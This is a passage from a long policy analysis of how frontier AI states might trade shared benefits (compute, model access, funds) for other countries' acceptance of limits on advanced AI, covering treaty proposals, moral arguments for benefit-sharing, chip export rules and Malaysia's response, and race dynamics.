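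That draft also invites voluntary contributions for several purposes, including research on AI safety and helping countries use safe AI. Judging by the Cali Fund's first 20 months, voluntary payments would probably not raise much money. The votes may be worth more, since a majority of smaller countries could at least stop the United States and China from loosening the limits for themselves. That would also make this version harder for the United States and China to accept.

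### Who would hold back

| Proposal | Who holds back | Who receives, and what | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | The laggard | The laggard gets the leader's other research | The leader stops sharing, or the laggard resumes racing |
| Dennis and colleagues, including Justen's idea | Mainly countries that accept safety rules or cut back their own programmes | Those countries get resources, access to models or money | They lose the benefits |
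| O'Keefe | Coalition members, through safety regulation and limits on spreading models | Members get benefits that offset the burden of the rules | They risk losing the benefits |
| Belfield | All participating countries, through supervision of large training runs | Certified countries get advanced chips and wider access to AI | They can no longer import advanced chips |
| Adan and colleagues | Anyone able to spread dangerous capabilities | Countries now missing out get money, technology and training | Access depends on safety |
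| Scher and colleagues | Everyone, including the United States and China | Members get chips for permitted uses | Sanctions, loss of hardware and, as a last resort, force |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Everyone, including the United States and China | Members get chips for permitted uses, a vote and some voluntary aid | A dispute process, then possible "protective actions" |

The two draft treaties best match the restraint half of the bargain, because they would require the leaders to stop at a fixed level. O'Keefe and Belfield better match the benefits half, since they offer benefits that frontier states could withhold. However, they let those states keep advancing under safety rules. Stafford and Trager describe a different trade, in which one state shares and another holds back. Their argument for providing benefits continuously rather than all at once would still apply to an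 agreement that bound the leaders.

The strictest limits therefore come with the smallest benefits, partly because the proposals' authors disagree about the danger. Those who expect superintelligence to kill everybody think other countries should want the limit for its own sake, and give little thought to offering them benefits in return. Authors who think AI will be mostly beneficial want development to continue so that there is more to share. A cap would also leave the leaders with less new technology to offer.

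Governments could combine the two by attaching a government-financed fund, like the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, to a cap on training. The fund would not depend on AI profits, and excluded countries would have more to gain than the right to buy chips. The leaders seem unlikely to accept both the cap and the cost of the fund, since Amodei's 2026 proposals for slowing frontier AI development offer excluded countries nothing and still reject a general pause.

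### The moral claim to a share

All of these bargains treat benefits as a means of getting cooperation, so a country with nothing to offer has no particular reason to expect a share. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) instead argue from moral philosophy that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits.

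The paper opens with a case of withheld technology. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors got a similar instrument only after a Flemish surgeon demonstrated one in 1723. Most people would say the Chamberlens did something wrong, even though they had invented the forceps themselves.

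One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments for a general claim is based on human rights. People have rights to basic goods such as food, health care and education, so they have a claim to any technology that is necessary for providing those goods or is the best feasible way to do so. States have the first duty to meet that claim, but when they fail, the duty can pass to others who are able to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is not yet necessary in most cases, and that this argument no longer applies once people's basic needs have been met.

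The argument from beneficence, which has no such limit, holds that a developer should do an enormous amount of good if it can do so at little cost to itself. Critics can reply that building advanced AI is extremely expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost should be compared with the possible gains, which could be vast. That answer is weaker if sharing leaves developers unable to afford the next model, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that developers need a fair return to keep investing.

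They also appeal to luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. The authors think luckier people have some responsibility to make the outcome fairer. Many philosophers accept that the difference is unfair but deny that unfairness alone creates a duty to correct it.

Another argument is that AI developers should give something back because they have made money from a common effort. They draw on knowledge that people all over the world have built up over centuries, and on public universities, infrastructure and data. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this kind, saying that people need not pay for benefits they merely happen to receive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies collect public knowledge on an industrial scale to train models, rather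 than receiving it passively.

This resembles the old complaint about American barley and the Ethiopian farmers whose variety protected it from disease. But under genetic-resource agreements, payment goes to the country that supplied the material. Nobody can trace how much each person contributed to the world's knowledge, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would share the benefit with everyone.

The last argument is that the world economy's rules on trade, investment and natural resources often work against poor countries, and that those who profit from the system share responsibility for repairing the damage. Technology companies profit from it and have unusual power to help.

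None of the five arguments is decisive alone, as the authors say, and a reader who rejects duties to distant strangers will not accept all of them. Together they make a good case that developers may not keep all the benefits for themselves, but they do much less to settle how much developers owe. Inventors could still receive more than others, and the benefits could be shared through free access, subsidised prices, ordinary markets or direct payments.

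Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention two ways of paying. One is a global fund for AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for. The other is a "Windfall Trust" that would direct part of the returns from advanced AI to everyone alive. As they describe them, neither requires anyone to limit AI development in return.

### Can frontier states withhold what they owe?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not discuss trading benefits for restraint, but their view that people have a claim to share in AI's benefits makes such a trade harder to justify. If they are right, a frontier state that shares benefits only with those who first agree to restraint is putting a condition on something it already owes, like an employer who will pay last month's wages only in return for a favour.

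The people with a claim to the benefits are also not the ones who would break the agreement. Suppose frontier states supply clinics with a free model that detects tuberculosis from chest X-rays, and one government refuses to declare the AI chips on its territory. There is a strategic case for cutting off the model, since otherwise other governments will learn that they can cheat without penalty. But the patients did not hide any chips, and their claim to treatment is as strong as before.

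Some conditions on sharing AI benefits are easier to justify than others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for a right to benefit from technology, as distinct from a right to possess it. They accept limits on sharing knowledge that could cause serious harm, and suggest delivering the benefit through tools or services instead. A frontier state could therefore withhold a dangerous model's parameters and still respect this right by letting clinics use the model safely. Cutting off the clinics because their government voted against the frontier state's wishes would need a different justification.

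One compromise would be to give every country medical and educational tools, but reserve advanced chips, data centres and research partnerships for countries that complied with the limits on advanced AI. The human-rights argument supports this split because it covers only basic needs. The other four arguments cover more than that, so people would still have some claim to the conditional benefits, though frontier states could argue that preventing a catastrophe outweighs that claim.

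The compromise weakens the bargain, because the more generous the guaranteed minimum, the less a government loses by staying out. This matters most for the poorest countries, which may want basic services more than data centres, and less for the countries most able to host a rival developer, because they are likely to want chips and investment.

Excluded countries have a further reason to be careful about accepting benefits in exchange for their support. A government that accepts medical tools on these terms also accepts that frontier states may take the tools away, and it will find it harder to argue later that its people had a right to them.

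Excluded countries could also argue that they should not have to give anything in return for restraint. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that developers who expose the whole world to a risk may owe compensation for it. On that reasoning, excluded countries would be trading their buy-in for a share of the benefits and protection from the danger, both of which frontier states already owe them. Frontier states could answer that every government has a duty not to shelter a dangerous AI project, so excluded countries owe their buy-in too. Even if both sides were right, an agreement would be useful, because neither can rely on the other to do its duty without one.

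## What do excluded countries want, and what could they withhold?

Excluded countries mostly ask for the means to build and govern AI themselves. They set out many of their demands at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions, and its main product is a summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia.

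### Money, access, compute, capacity and a vote

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) contains the broadest list of demands. It calls for mandatory technology transfer, more open-source AI, and a Global Fund on AI to help pay for infrastructure in developing countries. The South Centre also wants governments to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries share in the gains from their national data and control how others use it. Species-rich countries made much the same claim about plants in the 1990s.

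The demand for money has little backing so far. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, lists a report by the UN Secretary-General on how to pay for AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries. The report's title refers to "voluntary financing options", and the Cali Fund has shown how little those can raise.

Developing countries want computing power as well as money to buy it. In the 2025 resolution that created the Dialogue, the General Assembly asked it to discuss how these countries can build capacity in high-performance computing, according to the United Nations. At India's AI summit in February 2026, panellist Bella Wilkinson suggested that countries with few resources could pool their compute (Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026)). CADE reports that some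 campaigners want a "CERN for AI", a public computing facility open to researchers from developing countries.

Access to finished models comes lower on the list. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from UN ODET, reports the co-chairs' conclusion that countries need "capacity, not access alone". The South Centre says that access without the ability to use it does not count as inclusion. The African Union's 2024 strategy also emphasises capacity. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the union's plans for infrastructure, skills and research, and its concern that data centres could threaten water supplies. The strategy does not bind the union's 55 members, but about 13 African countries had their own strategies or drafts by July 2025.

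Finally, excluded countries want a say in the rules. The G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, wants equitable participation in AI governance and a central role for the UN. It also asked the Dialogue's organisers not to hold sessions at the same time, because many of its members' delegations are too small to cover more than one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Indian summit that AI's future could not be left to a few wealthy countries or billionaires (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026)).

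China has tailored its offers to these demands. It has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and supports a new UN-promoted network of training centres, whose founders include a Shanghai university (Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026)). China's ambassador in Geneva told the Dialogue that countries have a right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, and neither report says how much money China would provide. But even a modest Chinese offer would weaken an American threat to withhold benefits, because the threatened country could turn to China. Conditional benefits would work much better if the United States and China agreed on the conditions.

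### Do they want restraint?

The South Centre's seven requests do not include a limit on how capable AI may become, and neither do the co-chairs' four areas of agreement. Individual governments may still have raised the idea. Many want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that would limit one use of AI rather than the capabilities of the most advanced models. Restraint therefore does not appear to be a leading demand of excluded countries as a group. This casts some doubt on Scher and colleagues' expectation that most governments will join a strict agreement because they fear superintelligence.

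Some of the demands also conflict with restraint. A ban on transferring dangerous models would limit the open-source AI that the South Centre wants to promote, and mandatory technology transfer could spread the knowledge such a ban is meant to contain.

Excluded countries might also see a cap on training as a way to keep them behind. American and Chinese companies trained most of the models that already exceed the cap in Scher and colleagues' plan, and the plan would bar newcomers from training models on the same scale. India stayed out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it objected to a similar inequality.

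The South Centre does not make this argument about training caps, but it does want countries to keep "policy space" to regulate AI in their own way. The World Internet Conference comes closer when it argues that countries that use export controls for strategic advantage make others less willing to take part in AI safety. This Chinese-led body has an obvious reason to say so, since China is the main target of the controls. Still, a government will probably be suspicious of a safety treaty proposed by a country that has just cut off its access to chips on security grounds.

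If a cap stopped American and Chinese companies too, countries below it could use better methods to narrow the gap. The hierarchy would be much more likely to last under an agreement that restricted the countries receiving chips but let the leaders keep advancing. Excluded countries that worry about falling further behind therefore have some reason to prefer the strict treaties to the mild ones, provided they trust the leaders to comply.

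### Malaysia and the American chip rule

Frontier states need help from countries that build no frontier models, as a recent dispute over data centres shows. Chinese companies have been unable to import the most advanced American AI chips since 2022, so some rented them abroad. For example, a cloud company in Singapore could buy 5,000 chips, install them in Malaysia, and let a Chinese developer train a model on them over the internet, without any chip entering China.

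The US Commerce Department issued a rule limiting remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt.

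The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the threshold, so the rule would cover the 5,000 chips in the example. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

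The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because the department thinks companies there are more likely to divert them. American-owned companies are exempt if the supplier files reports.

The department also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. This threat suggests that the department cannot enforce the rule alone. American officials can refuse a licence, but they need local authorities to find out who uses the chips in a given building. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including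 Malaysia. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

Malaysia had a lot to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion (Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Even before the rule came out, bankers said about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled (Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

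Malaysia's government gave way quickly. It was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Two days after the rule appeared, the trade minister told data centres to comply, although he had seen no evidence that their tenants had re-exported chips illegally (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia told data centres not to host or serve them.

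Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would let the United States require American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But he refused to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to develop its chip industry.

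The United States valued Malaysia's cooperation enough to threaten penalties to get it, but Malaysia needs American chips and investment more than the United States needs Malaysian sites. The episode is fairly good evidence that pressure can secure promises of cooperation without a bargain. It is too early to know how well Malaysia will keep those promises. A government acting under threat can pass a law and then inspect as little as possible, but an AI agreement would need inspectors who actually look for hidden chips.

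### What countries could withhold

Excluded countries' leverage depends on which of them have something frontier states need, how fast those states could replace it, and whether the countries that have it could jointly refuse to supply it.

| What they could withhold | Main holders | Time to replace | Prospects for joint refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and components | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Many years for the most advanced | Few holders, but all rely on the United States for security |
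| Minerals | China for rare earths; Congo for cobalt | Months to years, depending on the mineral | Weak outside a few concentrated markets |
| Sites and power for data centres | Gulf states, Malaysia, India, Brazil | A few years for a large site | Weak, since they compete for investment |
| Data and labour | Most countries | Days or weeks for routine work; longer for rare data | Very weak |
| Markets | The European Union, India, Brazil | No direct substitute, though companies can do without some markets | Strong within the EU, weak elsewhere |
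| Enforcement of chip controls | Countries that host or trade in chips | No full substitute for local officials | One refusal can be enough |
| Votes | All UN members | No substitute where everyone must agree | Fairly strong, since the G77 already negotiates as a bloc |

The strongest leverage is over chip manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting them, chipmakers could keep using the machines they had, but would struggle to expand production and would eventually need parts and repairs.

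The Dutch government has used this power mainly to support the United States. Since 2019, at American urging, it has not allowed ASML to sell these machines to China. The machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate by cutting off the supply of those parts. A rich ally with this much leverage would probably use it to seek a voice in setting the limits, or better terms for its own companies, rather than a fund for poorer countries.

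China has shown that withholding minerals can work. In late 2025 it agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, and in exchange the United States suspended an expansion of its trade blacklist for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). But China is a frontier state, and its power comes from refining as well as mining. Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. Prices rose sharply, but withholding cobalt would put little pressure on AI companies, because most of it goes into batteries and alloys and AI chips need very little.

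Countries that host data centres gain bargaining power once the centres are built, a shift that the economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain". A company can choose another site before construction, but once it has spent billions of dollars, it has more to lose if the government asks for better terms. However, AI chips become outdated within several years, and a host that seized a data centre or taxed it too heavily might get no replacements. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia could improve their terms by refusing to undercut one another, though so far they have competed for the same projects.

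Data are hard to withhold once they are public. Thomas's advocacy article *Large Looting Models* describes Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from more than 100,000 species, apparently without any attempt to negotiate with the communities that supplied the original samples. Communities have a little more control over data that nobody has collected yet. The British company Basecamp Research collects new samples under agreements with communities and national parks. Thomas argues that the company still gets the data very cheaply, since investors value its collection long before anyone earns a royalty.

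The workers who label data and check AI answers have even less leverage. In 2024 the American company Scale AI shut its task platform to workers in Kenya and kept operating elsewhere. Governments cannot easily withhold their most skilled people either. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad.

A large market gives a country more leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that India was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. India showed it could shut out a foreign technology company when it banned TikTok in 2020, despite the app's roughly 200 million Indian users, but TikTok's owner kept growing elsewhere. Banning the best AI models would cost American companies future sales, but it would also deprive Indian businesses of a useful tool. India could therefore sustain a demand for local data centres or lower prices more easily than a complete ban.

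A single country can undermine chip enforcement by refusing to take part, because smugglers can move chips through it even if all its neighbours cooperate. A country that refuses access to a plant has less leverage, since a drug company can get the plant from another country. A small state with a port and a permissive company register therefore has some leverage over chip enforcement, but it is also an easy target, because a frontier state can concentrate its threats on one government. Joint refusal would mainly protect the countries involved from retaliation.

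Excluded countries' votes confer legitimacy, which some frontier states value more than others. In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI and sought wide support for it, so both saw some value in those votes. But in September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Withholding approval might therefore matter more to China, which presents itself as a partner of developing countries. The next UN Dialogue on AI governance, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will have a co-chair from Saint Kitts and Nevis (the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). That gives a very small country some influence over the agenda, but no power to make frontier states accept a result.

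### Who could bargain, and for whom?

The countries with the most leverage least need the benefits that excluded countries usually request. The Netherlands does not need help training civil servants to use AI. The Gulf states have energy and money to invest, and some want to become AI powers themselves, but they still depend on American chips. The November rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

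Malaysia, India and Brazil have some bargaining power because frontier states want their markets, sites or enforcement powers, but they can't do without foreign technology. Countries such as Malawi and Senegal have little to offer beyond their votes and a promise to cooperate if they ever receive chips, so they would get almost nothing if each country negotiated a separate deal.

Countries with little leverage would do better if those with more negotiated for everyone, as has happened before. Governments expanded the ozone treaty's fund largely to bring in China and India, but it also paid for projects in many smaller countries that posed little threat to the ozone layer. Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses led to a system that helped developing countries in general.

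A similar coalition on AI has some basis. The Emirates supported the G77's position in preparations for the Geneva Dialogue, according to the UAE Mission to the UN. But a country gives up very little by supporting a joint statement. A harder test would be whether the Emirates kept demanding a general fund if the United States offered them more chips to drop it. Poorer countries could make that deal less attractive by withholding their votes from something else the Emirates wanted, but the chips would probably be worth more to the Emirates.

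### Would conditional benefits make countries dependent?

A country that accepts conditional benefits gives the provider a way to punish it. If a ministry of education builds its lessons around an American AI model, local developers may lose their best customer, and after five years the country may have nobody who could replace the service. The provider could then threaten to withdraw it in a dispute about trade or military bases, even if the country had kept all its promises about AI.

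Okolo and Raji describe a broader dependency, in which countries adopt systems designed for other places and trained mainly on Western data. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that the United States could use benefit-sharing to reinforce its dominance, much as governments use foreign aid to gain influence. At the Geneva Dialogue, an official from the UN's disaster-risk office said countries should not become dependent on technologies they cannot question, adapt or govern.

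The objection is strongest when the "benefit" is something the country could already get, as Malaysia could get chips before November. If the United States now offered easier licences to countries that signed an AI agreement, Malaysia could refuse, but it would be worse off than before the rule. Its signing would therefore be weak evidence that it considered the agreement fair.

Supporters of a bargain can reply that many countries already depend on foreign AI, without any agreement to protect them. At a session in Geneva, El Salvador's vice president, Félix Ulloa, said that the country's president got free use of xAI's platform through an agreement with Elon Musk, and that every pupil in the state school system now has an AI tutor (United Nations, *Bridging AI divides*, 2026, automatic transcript). The benefit is real and came quickly, but it was a favour from one company's owner, and other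 countries have no right to the same deal.

A negotiated entitlement could be safer than a favour because it can limit the reasons for taking the benefit away. For example, an agreement might let a frontier state suspend chip sales only after an independent panel had found a breach, and only with six months' notice. It might also forbid suspension over unrelated disputes. Malaysia had no such protection in November. The American rule took effect three days after it appeared, while public comments are open until January 2027.

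A written right does not guarantee delivery, as North Korea found with the two reactors it was promised and as non-nuclear countries have found with disarmament. It could even do harm if governments relied on it and stopped developing alternatives. But an agreement would at least define what counts as breaking the promise. Other members would also have some interest in objecting to a breach because they relied on the same rules, whereas a country that received a favour on its own would have no fellow members to turn to.

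The reply is most convincing for countries that already rely on foreign systems and are unlikely to build their own. El Salvador would lose very little by exchanging a private arrangement for an enforceable one, as long as the conditions concerned only AI safety. India has more to lose because it can still develop its own models and play suppliers off against each other. It would have good reason to ask for more before accepting limits on either.

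## Which AI benefits could be shared without undoing the restraint?

Regular payments and supervised access to AI would be least likely to undermine an agreed limit. Chips, training methods and downloadable models are closer to what excluded countries ask for, but they are also what a country would need to build or run the systems the agreement restricts, and a supplier usually can't take them back.

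Dennis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of benefit: resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money. The risk of sharing each depends heavily on how the supplier delivers it. For example, a country that rents computing power needs the supplier every day, while a country that owns chips needs the supplier again only when the chips become outdated.

| Benefit | Can the supplier stop it later? | Could it spread dangerous capabilities? |
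|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the country | Only by refusing replacements | Yes, if enough of them escape monitoring |
| Rented computing power | Yes, quickly | Less easily, since the operator can check large jobs |
| Training methods and expertise | No | Yes, if they apply to frontier models |
| Datasets | No | Rarely |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, quickly | Some users may misuse it, but the supplier can limit what it does |
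| A downloadable model | No | Yes, if the model itself is dangerous |
| Regular payments | Yes | Only if the recipient spends them on a dangerous project |

### Compute, expertise and data

Frontier states could share compute through a common pool, much as European countries share the particle accelerators at CERN, or they could pay part of the cloud bills of selected users. Suppose a Kenyan company wants to adapt an existing model to give farming advice in Kikuyu, and a fund gives it $50,000 of computing time at a commercial data centre. The fund can raise, cut or end the grant as the work changes, and the data centre's operator can check from the pattern of use that the company is not training a large new model.

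Nobody can run the same check on chips in an undeclared building. Engineers have proposed building controls into the chips, but Dennis and colleagues say such controls need much more research.

Rented compute therefore suits frontier states better than it suits recipients, who mostly want capacity of their own. A regional pool run by several recipients might be a reasonable compromise. It would be harder for a single frontier state to shut down, and inspectors could still monitor the largest computing jobs.

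A supplier cannot take back expertise it has shared, as nuclear exporters found with the physicists they trained. But a course on testing models or adapting them to local languages adds little to a country's ability to build a frontier model, while detailed methods for large training runs could add a lot. Recipient countries may also lose the people they train. By one estimate for 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

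Sharing datasets carries less risk. The Aya project, run by the Canadian developer Cohere, collected text in dozens of languages that AI companies had neglected, and anyone can use that text to improve a model. Open data like this is good aid, but it works poorly as a reward for restraint because a country that breaks the agreement can still download it.

Each of these resources is also much less useful without the others. A country with chips but no engineers can't do much with the chips. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. Cables and power lines are probably the safest resources to share first, because they are useful with or without AI and bring a country no closer to a frontier model.

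### How sharing technology can restart a race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to deploy a powerful technology first. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. A state can deploy the technology now or wait until it knows more.

A state that deploys must also choose how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version improves its chance of winning the race, but the risk of a disaster that harms both sides rises as the version gets closer to the limit of what the state understands. A state at the top level can deploy safely and is sure to succeed unless its rival gets there first.

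The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets a payoff between 0 and −1, and a disaster gives each state −1. The size of the loser's loss measures what the paper calls enmity, or how badly each state would take the other's victory. Even bitter enemies would rather lose than suffer the disaster, but they may still accept some risk of disaster to avoid losing.

Sharing technology can change whether a trailing state waits or deploys AI early. As a simplified example, suppose deploying early carries a 10% risk of disaster. Before the transfer, the state has a 2% chance of winning if it waits and a 5% chance if it deploys early. Shared chips and methods raise those chances to 20% and 30%, so the gain from deploying early grows from 3 percentage points to 10.

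| Situation | Cost of losing | Expected payoff from waiting | Expected payoff from deploying early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0.6 | −0.59 | −0.61 | Wait |
| After the transfer | 0.6 | −0.48 | −0.46 | Deploy early |
| After the transfer, with less enmity | 0.3 | −0.24 | −0.28 | Wait |

Before the transfer, the trailing state holds back because deploying early would add a 10% risk of disaster and barely improve its chance of winning. After the transfer, deploying early improves that chance enough to be worth the risk. The leader may then take more risk too, because winning quickly would end the race before its rival caused a disaster.

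If the trailing state caught up completely, the danger could fall again, because it could deploy a version it understood well, with the same chance of success and less risk. In the model, a close race is safer than an uneven one when enmity is high and the trailing state's cruder technology works fairly well. Otherwise, catching up makes the race more dangerous. A frontier state is very unlikely to share enough to give up its whole lead, so a benefit-sharing agreement is more likely to leave the recipient only partly caught up.

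Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, where enmity between two states is fairly low, both avoid the most powerful AI available if each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they always use it. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each use safer, but it could make a disaster more likely overall because both states would start using the AI. Large enough improvements would reduce the danger, and even small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high.

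The deal that Stafford and Trager model, in which the leader shares other discoveries to keep a laggard out of the race, is compatible with this. It works best if those discoveries are of little use for the forbidden work. AI chips and training methods are useful for both permitted and forbidden work, so they are a bad choice for such a deal.

Most excluded countries are too far behind for any plausible transfer to make them contenders. The danger comes from the few with money, researchers and a serious rival, and the model's three levels of knowledge are too crude to show how much help any of them could safely receive. But in the model, reducing enmity never raises the lowest achievable risk of disaster, so a benefit that made a rival less afraid of losing would be safer than one that made it better at racing.

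### Selective access to Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also keep a model on its own computers and choose who uses it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of technology and cybersecurity companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, without releasing it to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. Under Project Glasswing, the companies could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools.

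Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners, which soon found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company then extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and each organisation had to meet its security requirements. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, of which only India is a developing country.

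This shows that a developer can share a dangerous capability abroad without handing over the model. Some of the benefit also reaches people without access. If a partner repairs a flaw in a widely used web browser, a bank in Lagos is safer too. Frontier states therefore could not withhold this part of the benefit from a country that broke the agreement.

Over the next few weeks, recipients proved to have little protection. In June the US government issued an export order that shut off other versions of Mythos. Some early testers, including the security company Dragos, kept the preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic release the newer Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted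 partners'*, 2026). Anthropic restored it first for a set of American organisations.

The government lifted the controls around 1 July. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the Commerce Department never explained the controls, even to Anthropic. If the developer did not know what had gone wrong, a foreign agency could hardly have kept its access by behaving well. Access that depends on both a company and its government is easy to withhold, but a country would be unwise to give up much for it without firmer guarantees.

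Anthropic still restricts access. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version as available to vetted defenders against cyberattacks and to life scientists. Anthropic judges individual organisations, but an AI agreement would also have to consider their governments' behaviour. A careful hospital could therefore lose access because its government had hidden chips.

### How long does access keep its value?

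A country has reason to make concessions for access to a model only while it cannot get a similar one elsewhere. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of several tests.

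On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when the developer published Kimi's parameters in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

A country that lost access to the best public models that day could therefore have switched to Kimi, which roughly matched the frontier of early September. A school system would barely notice the switch. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

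Other measures show a somewhat larger gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests may measure the gap better. All these comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models.

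Access to a model like Mythos could keep its value longer. In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. If that was right, Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027, although they might not publish the parameters. A few months' head start is very valuable to someone repairing software before attackers catch up, but much less valuable to a government deciding whether to accept a ten-year limit.

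Frontier states could keep rewarding restraint by offering each new model as it came out. But a strict cap on training would stop the supply of better models. If everyone obeyed it, the advantage of access would stay at a few months' worth of progress, and it would shrink if open-weight developers found better methods that complied with the cap. A ban on publishing dangerous models would keep access to those models scarce, but many recipients would reasonably see that as rewarding them with something the agreement had taken away.

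Falling costs also make the reward less valuable. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

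Suppose a frontier state promises a poorer country AI services that would cost $100 million a year at today's prices. If prices fell at the average rate, the same services would cost about $7.7 million after one year and $600,000 after two. The state would have kept its promise, but the country could then buy the services itself and would have little reason to fear losing them. A promise of $100 million to spend on AI would keep its value much better.

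Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. The yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score also slows, from 75-fold at first to 4.7-fold after two years. And a hospital still has to pay staff to check a model's answers. Even so, price is less of an obstacle than it was. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues estimated that moderate use of a leading model cost $18 a month, or about 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. At Epoch's average rate, the same performance would have cost about 11 cents a month two years later.

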